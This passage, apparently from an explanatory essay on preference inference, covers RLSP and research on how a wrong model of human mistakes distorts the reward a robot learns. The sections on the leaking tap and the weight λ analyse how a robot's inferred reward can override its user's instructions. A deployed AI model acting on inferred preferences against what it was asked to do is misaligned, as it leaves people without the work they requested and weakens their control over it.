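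If the robot's dynamics model doesn't include dust settling, the robot can only explain the dust on the vase by inferring that somebody put it there on purpose. Adding dust settling to the dynamics fixes this, but then the vase raises the same problem as the tap. Alice could have wiped the vase on any of the past 30 days and didn't, so a model that assumes she acts near-optimally implies that she would rather have the dust than spend a minute wiping it off.

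RLSP would miss people's preference for oxygen in the atmosphere. Shah and colleagues think this kind of error matters little for household robots but may become important for more capable AI systems. RLSP could also infer a preference people don't have. Human activity has raised carbon dioxide levels, so a robot that treats the results of human activity as intended might infer that people want more carbon dioxide.

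A robot can infer a preference that the person doesn't have. Ramachandruni and Chernova compared real people's fridges with ones that followed fixed rules, such as putting eggs on the top door shelf. Each person's arrangements were less consistent than the rule-based ones, which suggests that people often don't mind which of several places they use. A robot that sees the fridge once may assume that whichever shelf the eggs are on that day is the one the person prefers. According to *EgoAsk*, learned placement preferences guide robots as they tidy up and set tables.

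### Doing better than the person

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that a good model of human mistakes is essential for any system meant to make better decisions than people do. He calls this model "the main affair". A perfectly accurate model of Alice predicts that she will leave the tap alone tomorrow, and a robot that does what she would do will leave it alone too. Accuracy usually makes a model better, but here it isn't enough. To improve on her behaviour, the robot has to discard parts of it, and only a model of her mistakes can identify which parts.

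More data would not remove the difficulty. Christiano imagines having a complete table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations, and unlimited computing power to study it. Working out from the table what the person wants would still be an open problem. Simple models of human error can be good enough for narrow tasks where people behave roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another. Christiano doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company, and expects a full description of human imperfections to be about as hard to write as one of human behaviour.

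Defenders of state evidence can reply that they never meant it to set a robot's tasks. Shah and colleagues present the state of a room as particularly useful for finding out which side effects people want to avoid. They aren't sure that a robot should infer tasks from it, because the robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice has given it. Lindner and colleagues also say that state evidence can't completely replace other ways of telling a robot what to do. On this view, Alice chooses the tasks, and the state of her home helps the robot avoid ruining anything while it does them. The robot only needs to be about as careful with vases as Alice is.

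This reply works for vases, because a vase stays intact if everyone ignores it, but many other things in a house deteriorate. Washers wear out, batteries run down and gutters fill with leaves. The current state of anything that needs maintenance may reflect the last time somebody paid attention to it, and leaving it alone lets the damage continue.

### Hazards that nobody has dealt with

Smoke alarms are a good test of the reply, because people overwhelmingly say they want them and many don't maintain them. The *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024), produced for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, covered 1,060 households, and interviewers tested alarms in 985 of them. Nine in ten households called smoke alarms extremely necessary. Yet an estimated 16% of American households had no working smoke or carbon monoxide alarm, nearly always because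 the alarms they owned didn't work. A third of households with smoke alarms never tested them.

A robot that assumes people act near-optimally would see an alarm with a flat battery, note that replacing the battery takes two minutes, and infer that the family doesn't value a working alarm. The survey suggests that many families don't know their alarm is faulty. Among households that believed all their alarms worked, 16% had at least one with a fault.

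Homes without a carbon monoxide alarm look alike, but households lack one for different reasons. About 45% of households had no alarm. When interviewers asked these households why, 33% said the home hadn't come with one, so the missing alarm was a default. Another 11% had never got round to replacing an old alarm, and 20% of the renters said it was the landlord's responsibility. The 19% who thought they didn't need an alarm gave the only one of these answers that clearly expresses a preference. Even that preference may rest on poor information, since 61% of all households said they knew little or nothing about these alarms.

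People may not know or admit their real reasons for not having an alarm, and if a home came without one, that doesn't explain why nobody has bought one since. But a robot that assumed every missing alarm was a deliberate choice would clearly be wrong about many of these homes.

If the robot only avoids touching the alarm, the family is no worse off than before the robot arrived, except that they may now assume it would tell them about a problem. A robot that follows an inferred reward can do more harm, because that reward can outweigh an instruction. Shah and colleagues add the inferred reward to λ times the specified reward. They acknowledge that the two will often conflict, since the inferred reward usually favours keeping things as they are and the specified reward probably calls for some change.

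Suppose Alice asks the robot to fix her tap, and the specified reward gives 1 for a working tap. If the robot has inferred a reward of −2 for a working tap because the tap has leaked for 30 days, it will do the repair only if λ, the weight on the specified reward, is above 2. Now suppose the quickest route to the sink would break a vase. Taking that route adds 1 to the specified reward, and the inferred reward for a broken vase is −1, so the robot will spare the vase only if λ is below 1. Alice wants both a working tap and an intact vase, but no value of λ gives her both.

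Shah and colleagues suggest separating the inferred reward into the task Alice was pursuing and the background conditions she maintained, such as intact vases. The robot would then combine only the background conditions with its instructions. That would stop it from copying her old errands, but it would probably treat the leak as a background condition, because the leak was there throughout her tasks.

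They also suggest that the robot could tell Alice when the inferred reward conflicts with her instructions, and ask her what she wants. This would work for the tap once she had asked for a repair, but it would not help a family that wrongly believes its smoke alarm works. The family would have no reason to mention the alarm, so the robot would find no conflict to ask about.

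## How large the errors in an inferred reward can be

The leaking tap is an invented case, and a robot with a slightly wrong model of Alice might still be roughly right about most of her home. Several researchers have tried to establish how much an inferred reward can differ from the true one when the human model is wrong. This is hard to test on real people, because nobody knows a person's reward function well enough to check the robot's answer. Asking them may not help, since the same biases may affect what they report. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021, *Human irrationality*) therefore simulated people, gave each one a known reward function and a known bias, and checked how well a robot could recover the reward from the behaviour.

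### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan and colleagues started from the Bellman equation, which describes perfect planning:

V(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

The maximum is over the available actions a, and the sum is over the possible next states s′. The value of a state is the immediate reward from the best action there, plus γ times the value of the state it leads to, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A perfectly rational person always takes the action that achieves this maximum. Chan and colleagues created a biased person by altering one part of the equation.

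| Part of the equation | What the biased person does instead | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | Takes better actions more often, but not always | Boltzmann rationality |
| The probabilities P | Misjudges how predictable outcomes are, or how likely good ones are | Illusion of control, optimism, pessimism |
| The reward r | Underreacts to large gains and losses, and may weigh losses more heavily | Prospect bias |
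| The sum of present and future reward | Cares about the best moment instead of the total | Neglect of duration |
| The discount factor γ | Discounts the future too steeply, or ignores it beyond a fixed number of steps | Short-sightedness |

None of these changes represents forgetting or habit, because the simulated person's choice still depends only on the current state.

### When inference does worse than guessing

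The first tests used 20 small decision problems with random dynamics, each with ten states and two actions. Three states gave rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 candidate reward functions. The robot watched up to 30 actions and used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate.

Chan and colleagues scored the robot by its log loss, which is −ln of the probability it assigned to the true reward function, so lower is better. A robot that assigned equal probability to all 64 candidates would score ln 64, or about 4.2.

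When the robot treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, with β at 10, it could score worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. A wrong human model can do this by making the robot confident of the wrong answer. In the leaking tap example, the robot's log loss would rise from 0.69 to 60.

In one example, a gridworld with icy floors and holes has a small reward close to the person and a larger one further away. A person who plans only four steps ahead doesn't take the larger reward into account, so they head for the small one. A robot that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

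The robot often did much better than under the Boltzmann assumption when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, such as treating someone who plans a fixed number of steps ahead as someone who discounts steeply. This suggests that a robot that knows Bob procrastinates may not need an exact estimate of his b, although Chan and colleagues didn't test that form of present bias.

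### What a short-sighted driver reveals

If the robot knows exactly how a person is biased, it can learn more from that person than from a rational one. In the random problems, this was true of every bias except prospect bias, if the bias had a suitable strength and the robot saw enough actions. Strong optimism helped most, followed by overestimating how random outcomes were, and then by Boltzmann rationality with β = 10.

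Mistakes can be informative, as in a choice between two mugs. A perfectly rational person always takes the better mug, whether they prefer it slightly or strongly. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes the better mug 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more than the other, and 88% of the time if it is worth 2 more. An observer who knows β can therefore estimate how strongly the person prefers it.

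Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation. The driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, which contains two slower cars, while keeping up speed. The robot is given the number of steps the driver plans ahead, and considers four candidate reward functions that differ in how much the driver cares about speed. The second and third columns below come from Bayesian inference over these four candidates, and the last two come from an algorithm that estimates a single set of weights.

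| Planning horizon | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward | Similarity of estimated to true weights (maximum 1) | Return from acting on the estimate (best possible 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the robot learned almost nothing. It gave the true reward function a probability of 25%, the same as a random guess among the four candidates. A driver who plans that far ahead merges between the two cars whatever their reward function. Drivers who plan three or five steps ahead also merge if they care little about speed, but they leave the road to overtake if they care a lot, so the bad manoeuvre shows how much they value speed. The last two columns are a best case, because Chan and colleagues started the algorithm's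 search at the true weights.

Procrastination could make finished chores informative in a similar way. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, a naive Bob with b = 0.75 does a six-hour job only if another day's delay would be at least as bad for him as two extra hours of work. A robot that knew this could infer from the finished job that he valued it highly. If the job was unfinished, the robot could infer only that a day's delay was less bad than that, so Bob might still want the job done very much.

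### How the reward error depends on the model error

No model of human behavior is perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model are as damaging as large ones. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two theorems about this, one discouraging and one encouraging.

In both, the person has true reward weights θ* and follows a policy π*, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot assumes a different policy, π̃, and chooses the weights θ̃ that make the observed actions most likely. Hong and colleagues measure the model error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(π* ‖ π̃), which is the average of ln(π*/π̃) over the actions the person takes. It is zero if the two policies are identical.

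The discouraging theorem applies to any decision problem with continuous actions, such as turning a dial. For any human model, any set of observed actions and any ε above zero, there is a possible person for whom

D(π* ‖ π̃) < ε in every state and for every θ, but ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ max ‖θ − θ′‖²

However small the model error is, the squared error in the inferred reward can exceed half of its maximum over all pairs of allowed weights.

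Hong and colleagues illustrate this with an abstract choice of a number between 0 and 1, which could be a thermostat setting. Suppose θ is near 0 if Alice likes a cold room and near 1 if she likes a warm one. The robot sees her choose the warmest setting once and infers that θ is near 1. But although Alice likes the cold, she has a strange fixation on a tiny interval around the warmest setting, where her probability density is a billion times what the model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, she almost never chooses a setting inside it, so the model describes her nearly perfectly. The robot still gets her preference wrong because the one choice it saw was a rare exception.

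Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to coincide exactly with the observed actions. Their encouraging theorem excludes such cases by assuming that both policies are strongly log-concave, with a constant c above zero:

E ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E D(π* ‖ π̃)

The left side averages over the data the robot might see, while the right side averages the model error over the states the person visits, using only the true weights. If the model error halves, the bound on the squared reward error also halves, so the bound on the distance falls by about 30%.

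Log-concavity concerns how the probability of an action changes with the reward weights:

ln π(a | s; θ′) ≤ ln π(a | s; θ) + ∇ ln π(a | s; θ) · (θ′ − θ) − (c/2) ‖θ′ − θ‖²

The condition requires the graph of an action's log probability against a reward weight to bend downwards everywhere, by at least c. Once an action starts to become less likely as the weight rises, it can't become more likely again. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, who will never switch to vanilla because the reward for chocolate rises. But they also describe a small gridworld in which moving up is the best action when a weight is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between, so a near-optimal policy there breaks the condition.

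Inattention also violates the theorem's condition that the curve always bends downwards. Suppose Bob thinks about watering his plant on one day in ten. The more he wants a healthy plant, the less likely he is to skip a day, but the probability of skipping never falls below 90%. The curve therefore falls and then levels off, so the theorem gives no guarantee for Bob, even though he is a realistic example.

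For short-sightedness, Hong and colleagues derive a separate bound on the model error. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the robot assumes γ̃, then

E D(π* ‖ π̃) ≤ 2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

Here, |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. The bound shrinks to zero as the two discount factors approach each other, but it can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a true one of 0.95, the bound is 320, even though an average divergence of 1 would already be a poor fit. It also applies only to people with a constant discount factor, which excludes people with present bias.

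The simulations were more reassuring than the formula. In three gridworlds, Hong and colleagues made the simulated person increasingly short-sighted or overconfident about controlling their movements. Small errors in the model of the person produced only small errors in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the horizontal position of the pad. Players tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the ten players' combined flights and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the robot a series of human models that each mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The reward error fell as the human policy's share of the mixture rose.

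That test was easier than real research would be, because every change moved the human model directly towards the right answer. A researcher who doesn't know the answer might correct only one of two biases that had been cancelling each other out. The robot also had to infer only one number, whereas a home reflects preferences about many things.

### Which departures a human model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked exactly how a person can differ from the robot's model of them before the robot learns the wrong reward, even with unlimited data. They used two standards for a correct reward: the weaker requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

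| Human model | Departures that preserve the best policies | Departures that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None, and the ranking may be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often in every state and every other action sometimes | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

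RLSP uses a maximum causal entropy model, which describes a person who seeks reward while keeping their choices as random as possible. The weight on randomness, like β, sets how closely the person's choices follow reward. A wrong value for either one multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

A robot using the Boltzmann model can infer the right preference even when a person's choices don't fit the model's exact formula. If Bob wants his shirt put away and does it on 60% of evenings, the robot will infer the right preference, whatever causes his lapses. But if he does it on only 2% of evenings, his most common action is no longer the best one, and the robot will infer the opposite. The same problem usually arises when someone has long neglected a chore or habitually fetches scissors from an inconvenient drawer.

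None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, under either standard, except in trivial cases where actions make no difference. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that even a nearly correct discount factor or nearly correct dynamics does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, although they had expected it to. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order. A distance near 0.5 means that the two are almost unrelated. However small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics, they could find cases in which the distance was about 0.5.

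Their example for the discount factor has three states, which could be rooms. Bob can walk from the bedroom to the kitchen directly or through the hall. Suppose the robot considers two reward functions that differ only in that the second adds 900 for entering the hall and subtracts 1,000 for going on from there to the kitchen. If the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.9, the later amount is worth 900, so the two changes cancel and the robot predicts the same behaviour from both reward functions. If Bob's discount factor is really 0.91, the changes leave a loss of 10 on the route through the hall, which could outweigh his real reasons for choosing a route. Scaling up both amounts would make the loss arbitrarily large.

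Wrong assumptions about dynamics cause similar errors. On a slippery floor, someone who tries to step right might land directly to the right or on either neighbouring diagonal, with equal probability. The average reward is 1 if every landing earns 1, or if landing directly to the right earns −1 and landing on either diagonal earns 2. A robot that wrongly believes a dry floor is slippery can't tell these two rewards apart, but on the dry floor the first encourages a step to the right and the second discourages it.

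Skalse and Abate also cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues on robots that are wrong about which actions are available to a person, as with the tenant whose lease forbids drilling. In some cases this error had a catastrophic effect on the inferred reward.

### Worst cases and ordinary people

Hong and colleagues' encouraging theorem and Skalse and Abate's results don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions. Skalse and Abate look for the worst case among all possible reward functions, so one bad case is enough to show that a model isn't robust, even if it works for most people. Hong and colleagues' discouraging theorem is also about a worst case, and it agrees with Skalse and Abate's results.

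The encouraging theorem does not cover Bob's walk through the hall. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one set of weights fits the data best, but in the hall example the robot's model predicts the same behaviour for a whole range of reward functions. The log probability is therefore flat across that range, which strong log-concavity rules out.

Few people would assign a reward of 900 to entering a hall, and a designer can rule out such rewards. RLSP rules them out automatically, because its rewards depend only on the current state and can't penalise Bob for taking one route to the kitchen but not the other. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may remove their counterexamples. The restriction helps only if the person's true reward is still allowed, which is hard to check.

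Hong and colleagues also disagree with Skalse and Abate about what counts as a large error. Suppose Bob very slightly prefers one shelf to another, by 0.01 with β at 1, so he uses it 50.25% of the time. If the robot estimates 49.75% instead, it will infer a preference of −0.01. Hong and colleagues would record a squared error of 0.0004. Skalse and Abate would record the largest possible error, since the inferred preference is the reverse of the true one. The smaller figure describes the harm to Bob better, because he hardly cares which shelf he uses. Skalse and Abate object that closeness in the weights doesn't show in general whether a reward is safe to act on. They also prove that ignoring very small rewards doesn't solve the problem, since a reward function can contain large numbers that have no effect on behaviour.

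Chan and colleagues' results are compatible with both. They studied people whose behaviour differed substantially from the Boltzmann model, and Hong and colleagues' bound allows a large reward error when the model error is large. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which combines their earlier results, cites Chan and colleagues as evidence that reducing the model error also reduces the reward error.

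For small errors in a human model, the ordinary case is probably a better guide than the worst case, but neglect produces a large error. Suppose the model predicts that someone will do a chore on 88% of days, and they do it on 2%. The divergence is about 2. If the unknown preference lies between −2 and 2, with β at 1, then c is about 0.105, and the bound on the squared error is about 38. The squared error cannot exceed 16 in that range, so the bound would be uninformative even if inattention did not break the theorem's assumption.

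### Newer guarantees

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, the squared error in the inferred weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. In earlier guarantees, which covered how well the inferred reward fits the behaviour, the error shrank only in proportion to 1/√n.

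The result holds even if the human model is wrong, but the estimate then approaches the weights that fit best under that model, which may not be the person's true weights. If the model treats a procrastinator as nearly optimal, more data will lead the robot to the wrong weights sooner.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot choose the conditions in which a person demonstrates a task, such as how heavy or slippery the objects are. Demonstrations under different conditions can distinguish reward functions that fit equally well under one set of conditions. In experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The main guarantees assume that the person is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. For other people, the guarantees include an additional error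 proportional to how far the person falls short of optimal, which could be large for someone who neglects a chore for months.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues infer the reward while the person is still learning how to act well. Their robot also sees each action as it happens.

### When the actions are missing too

In all these studies, the robot infers the reward from a record of the person's actions, which a robot that sees only a room doesn't have.

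The discouraging results largely carry over. Skalse and Abate prove a lemma in their 2022 paper that if a human model is sensitive to some error when the robot knows the person's behaviour, it remains sensitive when the robot knows only something calculated from that behaviour. This includes the probability of each final state, given the dynamics and the starting state. Two reward functions that lead to exactly the same behaviour therefore give the same probabilities for the final state of a room, and observing more rooms would not help the robot distinguish them.

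The encouraging theorem doesn't carry over so easily, because a single state can have several pasts. Suppose Bob's chair was under his desk two time steps ago and is there now. At each step he could either move it, out or back in, or leave it alone. If he moves it with probability q, the chair ends up under the desk with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

The first term covers moving the chair out and back, and the second covers leaving it alone twice. The total is 0.82 if q is 0.9 or 0.1, but only 0.5 if q is 0.5. The state fits a Bob who loves moving his chair exactly as well as one who hates it, and it fits an indifferent Bob less well than either. If the robot had seen his actions, it would have known which of the two was right. When it sees only the state, the log probability is high at both ends and dips in the middle, so the probability isn't log-concave, even though Bob follows the Boltzmann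 formula perfectly. RLSP adjusts an initial guess step by step, so without a strong prior its answer could depend on that guess.

Hidden information can also add its own error. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies robots that learn from people's comparisons when part of the state is hidden and the robot's dynamics are only approximate. With suitable settings, the resulting bias shrinks with the square root of the error in the robot's beliefs about the hidden part. Cutting the bias to a tenth would therefore require cutting the error in those beliefs to a hundredth. A room's past is also hidden, but a robot observing a room gets no comparisons to help it correct its beliefs.

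Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee requires independent demonstrations, and the hundreds of objects in a single state of a home aren't independent. If Bob works a second job for a month, the laundry, the post and the plants all suffer. A robot that treats them as separate evidence will become more confident that he doesn't care about his home, even though his second job explains all three.

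A wrong β may also do more harm in RLSP than Skalse and Abate's result suggests. RLSP adds the inferred reward to the robot's instructions, so the size of the weights matters as well as the ranking they produce. If two households have the same preferences but one acts on them twice as consistently, its inferred weights will be twice as large. With the same λ in both homes, the robot will then give its instructions less relative weight in the more consistent home.

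## Why behaviour alone cannot separate mistakes from preferences

Most of these errors start with a wrong human model, but a designer can't learn both the human model and the reward from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that many combinations of a human model and a reward function fit the same behaviour exactly, and that some of them contain opposite rewards.

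### Four explanations of a bare loft

Suppose Alice's loft has no insulation. Each winter she could insulate it or leave it bare, and she always leaves it bare. The robot knows this for certain, and it also knows what she would do in any other situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume such perfect knowledge so that nobody can blame the problem on a lack of data. All of the following combinations predict what Alice does:

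| Human model | Reward for insulating | Reward for leaving it bare |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximizer, who always takes the action with the higher reward | 0 | 1 |
| Perfect minimizer, who always takes the action with the lower reward | 0 | −1 |
| Someone who leaves lofts bare whatever the reward | 0 | 0 |
| Procrastinator, who puts off any job that takes effort today | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows work for any behaviour. If the robot assigns a reward of 1 to whatever Alice does in each situation and 0 to everything else, a perfect maximizer will do exactly what she does. If it then reverses the sign of every reward and replaces the maximizer with a minimizer, the behaviour stays the same. Every possible reward function fits her behaviour, because a human model can be a list of Alice's actions that ignores the reward.

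Watching a person under different conditions can resolve some milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. But seeing Alice in more houses wouldn't necessarily separate her mistakes from her preferences, since a suitable human model can account for whatever she does in each one.

The ambiguity also limits how well the robot can serve Alice. Suppose insulating the loft is worth either 1 or −1 to her, and leaving it bare is worth the opposite. The most the robot can lose is 2, by choosing the wrong action. If it tosses a coin, it gets 0 on average when the right action would have got 1, so its expected loss is 1 under either reward. If it favours one action, its expected loss is more than 1 under one of the two rewards. It therefore can't guarantee an expected loss below half the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann show, using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, that the same limit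 holds much more generally.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often have several theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a robot could do the same. They measure the complexity of a combination by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Applying the human model to the reward gives the behaviour, so any combination that fits must contain enough information to reproduce what Alice does. It therefore cannot be much simpler than her behaviour itself. The maximizer in the first row is close to this minimum, because it needs only a description of the behaviour and a few lines of code that assign 1 to each action she takes and pick the action with the highest number. The minimizer and the person who ignores rewards are about as simple, so a robot that prefers simple explanations will favour all three.

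The explanation people would find reasonable probably needs a longer program. It has to specify how far each of Alice's choices falls short of what she wants, and human biases are irregular. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and a full model of a human would have to include that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this informally, without a proof. Their point about opposite rewards is firmer. Negating any combination takes only a couple of minus signs, so simplicity can hardly distinguish what Alice wants from its opposite.

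Program length depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the correct answer is the shortest program, but they would need to know the correct answer first. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting a program's running time, or limiting the complexity of the reward or the human model separately, and find that neither change solves the problem.

Opposite rewards can both be plausible, so the problem remains even though nobody would build a robot that thinks Alice is a minimizer, trying to make herself miserable. Suppose Alice is playing poker with a strong hand that loses only if Bob has four tens, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confident manner that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites, but calling is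 rational in both cases, so an observer would need to know her reasoning to tell which reward is hers.

A designer can rule out the minimizer by assumption but must still choose between the first and last rows of the table, which is the choice that matters for the loft.

### Facts and value judgements

People make such judgements about each other every day, and they often agree. A friend who saw the loft would probably guess that Alice hadn't got round to it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their result applies to people too, so the friend must be relying on assumptions that can't be learned from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and suggest that people's agreement shows they share many of them.

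Some of these assumptions are about matters of fact, such as whether Alice remembers that her loft is uninsulated and whether she knows about a grant for insulation. A friend who assumes that she forgot could be wrong, and could find out by asking her.

Other assumptions are harder to check, and people disagree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, participants disagreed about which gamble it was rational to choose, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of survey questions can also change the values people say they hold.

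How much weight Alice should give to the future is at least partly a value judgement, so inspecting her loft cannot settle it. Suppose insulation costs $1,500 and would save her $90 a year for 30 years. If she discounts future savings by 5% a year, they are worth about $1,380 today, so she is right to leave the loft bare. At 0.22% a year, they are worth about $2,610, so she is making an expensive mistake. (This ignores any interest she could earn on the $1,500.) Households' saving decisions imply roughly the first rate, according to *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008). The second was a 40-year-old American's yearly risk of dying in 1996, and some philosophers and economists hold that the risk of dying is the only good reason to discount one's future well-being.

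Present bias raises the same question. Bob plans to fix his dripping tap tomorrow but leaves it today. Calling this a mistake means giving his plan more weight than his delay. Most people would probably do that, but Bob's behaviour includes both, so behaviour alone can't determine which should count more.

### When the human model is known

Even a correct human model may leave the reward uncertain. Economists meet this problem in dynamic discrete choice models, which they use to infer preferences from decisions people make over time, such as when to replace a car. With β at 1, the Boltzmann formula gives:

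ln (P(a | s) / P(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

Behaviour therefore reveals only differences between Q values. Alice's two actions give one difference, but there are two rewards to infer. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that economists often deal with this by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state, for instance that doing nothing is worth 0. The survey calls this assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but mispredict what people do when circumstances change.

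The survey gives an extreme example, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. If Alice insulates her loft 1% of the times she could, insulating gets a reward of −4.6 and leaving it bare gets −0.01. These rewards fit her behaviour perfectly. But they imply that she would behave the same way if insulation lasted twice as long, because the reward for insulating already includes the value of a warmer house.

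Researchers can sometimes separate mistakes from preferences by observing the same person in two environments that work differently enough. This assumes that her preferences stay the same and that their model of how she makes decisions is right in both environments. They can also treat the reward as known and infer something else. Anderson and colleagues, whom the survey cites, assumed that professional tennis players want to win each game, which let them infer what the players believed about their serves.

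Present bias makes the ambiguity more serious, because a robot may be more helpful if it weighs the future differently from the person it is watching. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). The paper's example is a gym membership, but the same numbers work for loft insulation. The rewards, one step apart, are −1 for buying the insulation, −16 for laying it and 30 for having a warm house. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. Once the person has bought the insulation, laying it is worth −16 + 15 = −1.

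People with these preferences could leave a house in three different states. Someone who sticks to the original plan has an insulated loft. A naive person buys rolls of insulation and never lays them. A sophisticated person foresees not laying them and doesn't buy any, so the house looks like one whose owner doesn't care about insulation.

Suppose the robot knows exactly how Alice discounts and how reliably she picks the better action. She already has the rolls. The effort of laying them counts as −6 for her, and the warmth would be worth 10 one step later. She gives that later warmth half weight, so the job is worth −6 + 5 = −1 to her. Her neighbour finds the work easier, so his effort counts as only −1, but he gets nothing from a warmer house. The job is therefore also worth −1 to him, and the two will always be equally likely to leave the rolls in the hall. Without the extra discount,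 Alice would gain 4 from the job and her neighbour would lose 1.

Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity arises in almost any environment where actions affect what happens next, unless both forms of discounting give the next step the same weight. Every reward function then has a counterpart that leads to the same behaviour in such a person but has a different best policy under ordinary discounting. Outside information can narrow the possibilities. If the robot knew from the price of hiring a fitter that the effort was worth 6 to Alice, it could work out that the warmth was worth 10.

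### Watching someone learn

People who are still learning what they like also provide evidence. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a "no-regret" learner, who makes mistakes at first but whose average loss from not taking the best action shrinks towards zero. A robot can find the learner's best action by always guessing that it is the learner's most recent one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the robot's total loss is at most 1 more than the upper limit on the learner's total loss.

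The robot may learn nothing else about the reward, though. Suppose Alice has three ways to heat her study and uses the electric heater every day. She would have no regret whether she found the other two useless or just as good. If the heater broke, the robot wouldn't know whether either of the others could replace it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this ambiguity for no-regret learners in general.

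The result is better for a learner who converges to Boltzmann behaviour. As in the choice between two mugs, this person's occasional worse choices show how strong their preferences are. If the robot knows β and the learner's own estimates approach the truth, the robot can recover the full set of rewards, up to a constant, with an average error that shrinks over time. However, someone who has never lived with an insulated loft may never form an accurate estimate of how much they would value one.

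*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) found in simulation that changes in behaviour can carry information about preferences. It describes someone with two buttons, each of which gives an apple or a banana at random. If this person knows that the buttons are the same, their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. But someone still learning what the buttons do, who gets an apple and presses the same button again, has shown a liking for apples. A robot can use this evidence only if it models the person as a learner. In a gridworld with 25 possible rewards, a robot that treated a learner's behaviour as fixed gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%. A robot that sees a room only once can't use this evidence, because it can't observe how behaviour changes.

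### What else could settle the loft

Beshears and colleagues distinguish the preferences that would explain a person's choices from the person's true interests, and list five warning signs that the two may differ. All five could apply to Alice's uninsulated loft. She may have left it as she found it, choosing materials and contractors is complicated, few people insulate enough lofts to learn from experience, salespeople may have influenced her, and the benefits are spread over decades.

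Economists have several ways to look for people's true interests in such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to all of them, because ticking a box or answering a question is also behaviour. Each method therefore needs its own assumption, but these assumptions are more specific than "people are nearly optimal", and some are easier to check.

A forced trial can help show whether a past choice was a mistake. Suppose roof repairs force Alice to spend a winter in an insulated house, much as the London strike forced commuters to try new routes. If she then insulates her own loft, she probably hadn't known how much she would value insulation. This assumes that the experience improved her judgement rather than changed her tastes. Credit card fees offer some evidence that people learn from experience. Beshears and colleagues report that new cardholders pay four times as much in fees as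 experienced ones, and that paying a fee makes someone a third less likely to pay it again the next month. Insulating Alice's loft and seeing whether she keeps it that way would be a poor test, because removing the insulation takes effort and inertia would favour keeping it.

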